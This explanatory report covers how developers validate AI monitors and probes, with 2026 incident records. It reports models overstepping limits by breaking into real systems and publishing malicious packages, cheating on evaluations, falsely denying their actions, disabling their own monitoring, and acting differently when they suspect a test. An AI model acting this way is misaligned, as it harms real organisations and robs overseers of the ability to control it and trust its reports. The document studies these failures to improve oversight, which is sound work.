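Companies also want probes that monitor ordinary conversations for signs of trouble. Labelled examples are scarce, so developers usually have a language model write the training conversations. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, October 2026) examines how many of these conversations a probe needs.

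The study covers probes for high-stakes situations, for replies that could harm a person, and for whether a reply follows the user's instruction. It evaluates each kind of probe on four to six datasets from different sources, such as medical records, chat logs and moral dilemmas. These datasets are more varied than the synthetic conversations, but several are also partly constructed, for example by pairing a real question with a standard refusal.

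The main probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies came close to their best performance with about 80 synthetic conversations, while those for instruction-following needed several hundred. When probes were trained on conversations of the same kind as the test, they reached half of their eventual improvement after only 7 to 11 examples, whatever they were detecting. This suggests that the difference isn't simply because instruction-following is harder to recognise.

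The main difference was coverage, meaning how well training on one kind of example prepares a probe for another. Training on high-stakes medical records helps a probe detect high-stakes chats. But a probe trained on unjustified refusals may not detect replies that contradict their source, although both are failures to follow instructions. Poor coverage explained 79% of the extra examples needed when the examples were synthetic, and 66% when they came from the same sources as the evaluation sets.

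Checkervarty offers a rough formula for planning. Suppose there are K kinds of conversation, and a probe trained on one kind has an AUROC of T on the others. A mixed training set then needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set of the right kind alone. If T is 1, the kinds are interchangeable and R is 1. If T is 0.5, one kind teaches nothing about the others and R equals K. For instructions, K is 6 and T on synthetic conversations was 0.80, which gives R = 3.0, while the measured value was 6.3. With conversations from the evaluation sources, T was only 0.59, the formula gave 5.1 and the measured value was 4.7. In this case, synthetic conversations made the kinds seem more interchangeable than they were.

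The next table shows this more directly. Each probe trained on one kind of conversation, and the figures are its AUROC on other kinds.

| What the probe looks for | Trained and tested on synthetic conversations | Trained on synthetic, tested on evaluation sets | Trained on the evaluation sources, tested on evaluation sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
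| Following the instruction | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Testing on a held-out kind of synthetic conversation therefore overestimated the detectors' performance, with scores 0.13 to 0.18 higher than on the evaluation sets. Yet for harmful replies and instructions, training on synthetic conversations worked about as well as training on conversations from the evaluation sources. The synthetic conversations were more misleading as a test than as training data, much like the injected bugs that He and colleagues used for bug detectors.

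Probes trained on synthetic conversations levelled off at typical AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.96 even with more examples, while probes trained on conversations of the same kind from the evaluation sources approached 0.99 to 1.00. Improving the descriptions given to the generating model helped more than adding examples. When its instructions listed the kinds of conversation in the evaluation, the AUROC for following instructions rose by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generating models. A team can list only the kinds it already expects, so this method does little to help probes detect novel kinds.

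### Detectors of harmful requests

Other probes are meant to detect harmful requests before the model answers. Such requests often contain alarming words, so a probe may learn little more than a list of those words. To test this, researchers write harmless requests that use alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a stuck computer program, and pair them with harmful requests that use the same words.

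Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for four open models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts built in this way, and evaluated them on held-out groups of prompts that share a type of wording. A second test used OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 that its makers' moderation labeled toxic. For the last column of the table, Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest and used the same threshold on OR-Bench.

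| Model | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic OR-Bench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.67 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 34% |

The threshold carried over much less well than the ranking of prompts. The probe for the largest model still had an AUROC of 0.84 on OR-Bench, but its recall fell from 90% to 34%. This can happen because AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 3 for harmful prompts, a mean of 0 for harmless ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 1.72 then catches 90% of the harmful prompts. If every score is two points lower in another dataset, the AUROC stays the same, but the threshold catches only 24% of the harmful prompts.

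The probes partly detected the appearance of harm. They beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A company whose customers often ask about medicine or security would therefore get far more false alarms than one would expect from a test on ordinary instructions.

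Tsatsos also cites a stronger negative result by Wang and colleagues, whose probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and phrasing. Simple word counts did as well as those probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

Changing the model affected the probes much less than changing the prompts. When Tsatsos applied each probe, without retraining, to two later models built from the original, the AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A probe can therefore still work after a change of model, at least in these families, but fail when people phrase their requests differently.

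The XSTest and OR-Bench results show that a threshold chosen on one collection can be badly wrong for another. A team can avoid part of this problem by setting the threshold on its own ordinary traffic, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did with chat responses. That controls the number of false alarms but leaves recall unknown. Both collections were made for testing, so the results don't show how many harmful requests the probes would catch in real use.

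## Records of AI agents in use: what monitors caught and missed

AI developers also run monitors on agents that do real work, and in 2026 several published some of their findings. Many of the faults in these records are natural. But nobody knows how many faults the agents committed in total, so testers can't calculate recall directly, as they can with injected faults.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

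OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write and change code. In March 2026, the company described a monitor that reviews the agents' trajectories, which are full records of what the agents saw, wrote and did during a task. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions and graded suspicious cases by severity. People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

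OpenAI's monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, according to IT Brief UK. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations, at most one in 10,000, reached the moderate level. Many of these were injected faults from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour.

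The natural cases included agents that disguised commands, tried to upload files to the public internet or got around a restriction with the help of another copy of the model. OpenAI thought most of this came from agents being too eager to finish the task. In a stranger case, an automated loop had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began to reply with text that imitated a user's orders, including one to delete files. It seems unlikely that anyone had included this behaviour in a test beforehand. If nobody had, the case is some evidence that a general language model can flag behaviour that nobody listed in advance.

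OpenAI also tested the monitor on staged sabotage, because it had found no natural examples of sabotage or scheming. The monitor caught every staged case, but OpenAI considered this test easier than real use and could not yet measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

This also limits what we can conclude from the absence of top-severity alerts. If cases of scheming were independent, a monitor with 90% recall would miss both of two cases only 1% of the time, but one with 10% recall would miss all of ten cases 35% of the time.

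SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that under 0.1% of traffic, mainly from bespoke or local setups, never reached the monitor. That is fewer than 10,000 of every ten million trajectories. Unusual setups may also be likely to have unusual faults, so the missing traffic could matter out of proportion to its share.

### Comparing the monitor with employee reports

In OpenAI's one measure based on natural faults, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through internal channels, as well as others that nobody had reported. Employees report only the faults they notice, which are mostly conspicuous, so this result does not show that the monitor has perfect recall.

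Suppose agents commit 1,000 faults, most of them subtle.

| | Conspicuous faults | Subtle faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Reported by employees | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 100 | 180 | 280 |

The monitor flags all 50 faults that employees reported but only 28% of all faults (280 of 1,000). The formula for two independent searches wrongly estimates the total as 50 × 280 / 50 = 280, which would mean the monitor had missed none.

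The comparison was still worth making, because if the monitor had missed a tenth of what employees happened to notice, OpenAI would have known the monitor had a problem. The monitor also found cases that employees overlooked, but the comparison doesn't show how many faults both missed.

OpenAI also runs several monitors on each trajectory, including older models, which reduces the risk that a model overlooks misbehaviour by a copy of itself. Using the overlap between the monitors' alerts to estimate how many faults they all missed would probably give too low a number, because models from one company are likely to miss similar faults.

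By October 2026, OpenAI had a system with several layers, which its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as activation probes, a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. If each layer receives only what the previous one flagged, the whole system misses any fault that the probes miss. Three such layers with 95% recall each would together catch about 86% of faults if their misses were independent.

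OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. Recorded incidents are better test cases than staged sabotage in one respect, because they occurred naturally. But they include only faults that somebody noticed, and developers may already have adjusted the monitor to catch them. Splitting the incidents by date, as in the test of vulnerability detectors, would be fairer.

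### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had autonomously broken into computer systems, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In one, a model reached a production database, and in another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

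Claude's test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* reports that the three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found them by searching stored transcripts after another company's disclosure, not through an alarm during the tests.

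Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used an AI agent to find transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and that the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff discovered the set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The scan never received these transcripts, so it would have missed the incident even with perfect recall on the ones it did receive.

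Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Even if the four incidents were independent, finding all four would show with 95% confidence only that recall is above 47%. They were probably not independent, because all four came from tests built by the same partner. Anthropic also knew by then what such incidents looked like. The search is much stronger evidence that there were few similar incidents than that there were few serious incidents of any kind.

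The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found another incident in its own tests in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network and deliberately allowed it to use the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

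AISI discovered the incident the same month and published a report on 4 August. Before resuming its most dangerous tests, it committed to restricting internet access, redesigning the tests and monitoring them in real time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) states that the institute had made these changes by October.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and adds that earlier system cards (the reports published with its models) had described both. By that account, none of the incidents was novel, but the categories are broad. A monitor that detects motivated reasoning about a failed software test may not detect it when a model is setting up fake accounts. A team that treats these as the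 same kind of behaviour will overestimate what its tests cover.

The base rate of unauthorised actions of this sort also differed widely between the two sets of tests, from 21% of AISI's runs to about 0.004% of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so the difference is weak evidence about the models. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 96% at the first base rate and 0.4% at the second.

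Other incidents affected organisations that were not part of a test. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI may have noticed the breach before September, but detecting it was of little use to the government until someone told it.

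ABC News reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. People who test monitors with injected faults normally assume that the monitor is running as intended, so the recall they measure does not cover such cases.

Developers sometimes act on problems before they become public incidents. According to thezvi's *openai shares some alignment problems*, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use for further testing after observing problems. Cases that a monitor stops early probably get less publicity than break-ins, so the published incidents may make monitors look worse than they are, but incidents that nobody noticed are missing altogether. Claude's break-ins happened in tests without the released models' cybersecurity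 safeguards, so they don't show what those safeguards would have caught.

### A monitor checked against natural cheating

AISI has also tested a monitor on natural faults that people found by hand. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going beyond its scope to reach the goal. The tasks were hacking exercises in which a model had to find a hidden sequence of characters. Models commonly cheated by searching the internet for the answer, attacking a computer that was not the target, or probing the evaluation software for a leak.

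Every model that AISI tested cheated at least some of the time. Nobody had told the models to cheat, so these are natural faults, even though the tasks were artificial.

The monitor was a language model that read each trajectory and labelled the trajectory as a whole and its individual actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how often it missed cheating. These examples are a better test than injected ones because they can't contain traces of injection and the models chose the methods themselves.

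The test still depends on how people found the examples. If they read whole trajectories chosen at random, the examples should be fairly representative. If they followed up suspicious results, the examples, like the employee reports at OpenAI, probably lean towards obvious cheating.

AISI warned that its figures for cheating are lower bounds, but did not publish the estimated miss rate, which readers could use to correct them. For example, if the monitor flagged 10% of trajectories, raised no false alarms and missed a fifth of the cheating, the true share of trajectories with cheating would be 12.5%.

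The same study tested two simpler ways of finding cheating. When AISI asked models about their own behaviour, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning was also insufficient, because it often didn't mention the cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for these actions. A monitor that performs well on staged cases with an explicit written plan to cheat could therefore miss much of this behaviour unless it also checks the actions.

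An ordinary security alarm caught one of the worst cases. AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model kept looking for a way around it. It eventually set off the alarm by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The alarm only had to detect an attempt to enter a protected system, not recognise a type of AI misbehaviour. Such alarms can catch novel ways of reaching a known target, but they don't help when the harm involves no protected system.

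### When models suspect a test

A staged test is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, which is becoming harder to assume. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviewed each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that treating it as a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 received such a score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

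*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic did not report how much the model's suspicion that it was being evaluated changed its behaviour, or in which direction. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

In a simple worst case, the first possibility would make a clean test result much weaker evidence. Suppose 1,000 staged tasks produce no bad behaviour. The rule of three then puts the rate of bad behaviour below about 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of the tasks and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 tasks are informative. They show only that the rate is below about 7% when the model suspects nothing.

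The second possibility may have played a part in the AISI incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran the model in a simulation of the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Believing it was in a test therefore can't fully explain its behaviour. The paper reports similar results for models from other developers and recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model suspected it was in one.

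Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Better training would be expected to improve behaviour in real use too, while test awareness would not. Another staged test would not settle the question if the models recognised it as a test.

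A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort a monitor's measured recall. If the model writes "this is probably a test" before it misbehaves, the monitor may learn to treat such remarks as a sign of misbehaviour, which makes them an injection artefact. The monitor might also make the opposite mistake and treat the remark as a valid excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

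Experts disagree about how much staged scenarios prove. AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations, and *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists this among their unresolved disagreements. The full report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models which recognise a test and adapt to it already threaten the validity of some alignment audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

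*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in pre-release tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent were getting weaker, some faster than expected. A monitor's recall may therefore be lower on a new model than on its predecessor, even if the faults are the same.

### Tests built from real traffic

OpenAI has responded by building evaluations from real use rather than invented scenarios. It takes conversations from ordinary traffic, has a new model continue them, and checks the replies for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes a similar approach, deployment simulation, alongside static tests, monitoring and attempts by auditors to provoke bad behaviour.

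Building tests from real traffic seems to make them harder to recognise. GPT-5 judged that it was being evaluated about 10% of the time in standard tests and substantially less often in those built from real traffic. But GPT-5.1 did so only 4% of the time even in standard tests. Both models are much older than Mythos 5.2, and the improvement may be smaller for a model that routinely looks for signs of a test.

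The main advantage of these records for validating detectors is that both the background and the faults can be natural. LIGO physicists had to calculate their signals before adding them to real noise, whereas here the model produces any fault itself, and the fault may be of a kind nobody expected. The ordinary conversations also give a realistic false positive rate, which staged tasks often don't.

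But someone still has to find the faults. If OpenAI searches the replies with the same monitor, it will miss any fault the monitor can't recognise, just as it would in real use. The method also works best for common faults. If one reply in 100,000 contains a particular fault, a million replies will contain only about ten examples.

Agents are also harder to replay than conversations. A new model may issue a different command from the recorded one, and the test must then simulate the computer's response. An implausible response could lead the model to treat the situation as a test. OpenAI has warned that the method cannot reveal some kinds of misalignment, including long-term scheming and deliberate underperformance on ability tests.

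### Auditing cases that raised no alarm

A developer can look for missed faults by reading a random sample of the trajectories that its monitor did not flag. If reviewers read 3,000 out of ten million such trajectories and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% contain one. That still leaves room for about 10,000 trajectories with missed faults.

| Unflagged trajectories read, with no fault | Upper limit on the share with a fault | Upper limit on missed faults in ten million |
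|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But they set only a weak lower limit on recall. If the monitor had caught 1,000 natural faults in the same traffic, a clean sample of 3,000 would show only that its recall is above about 9%, or 1,000 out of a possible 11,000 faults. To show that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would have to rule out more than about 111 missed faults, which takes a clean sample of about 270,000. At five minutes per trajectory, that is more than eleven years of full-time work for one person.

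Six of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs involved a break-in. Reviewers who read 3,000 of the runs at random would have had only about a 12% chance of seeing any of those six.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 20,000. An AI reviewer can read far more, as Claude did in Anthropic's search of 9.2 million transcripts, but then someone has to measure its recall. Mixing in a few known natural faults would show whether the reviewer finds them, but this again tests only known kinds.

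A developer can get more from the same effort by reading the most suspicious unflagged trajectories first. If reviewers take their 3,000 from the 100,000 with scores just below the monitor's threshold and find no faults, the upper limit for that group is about 100 missed faults. The sample sets no limit for the other 9.9 million, which would include any fault that the monitor scored as normal. To look for novel faults, reviewers therefore also have to select some unflagged trajectories at random.

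No audit covers trajectories missing from the records. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check separately whether monitors cover every internal use of agents and whether those monitors would detect an agent that had escaped control. Reading a random sample can help with the second question, but it would not have found Anthropic's fourth incident if the sample had come from the same 141,000 transcripts as the first search.
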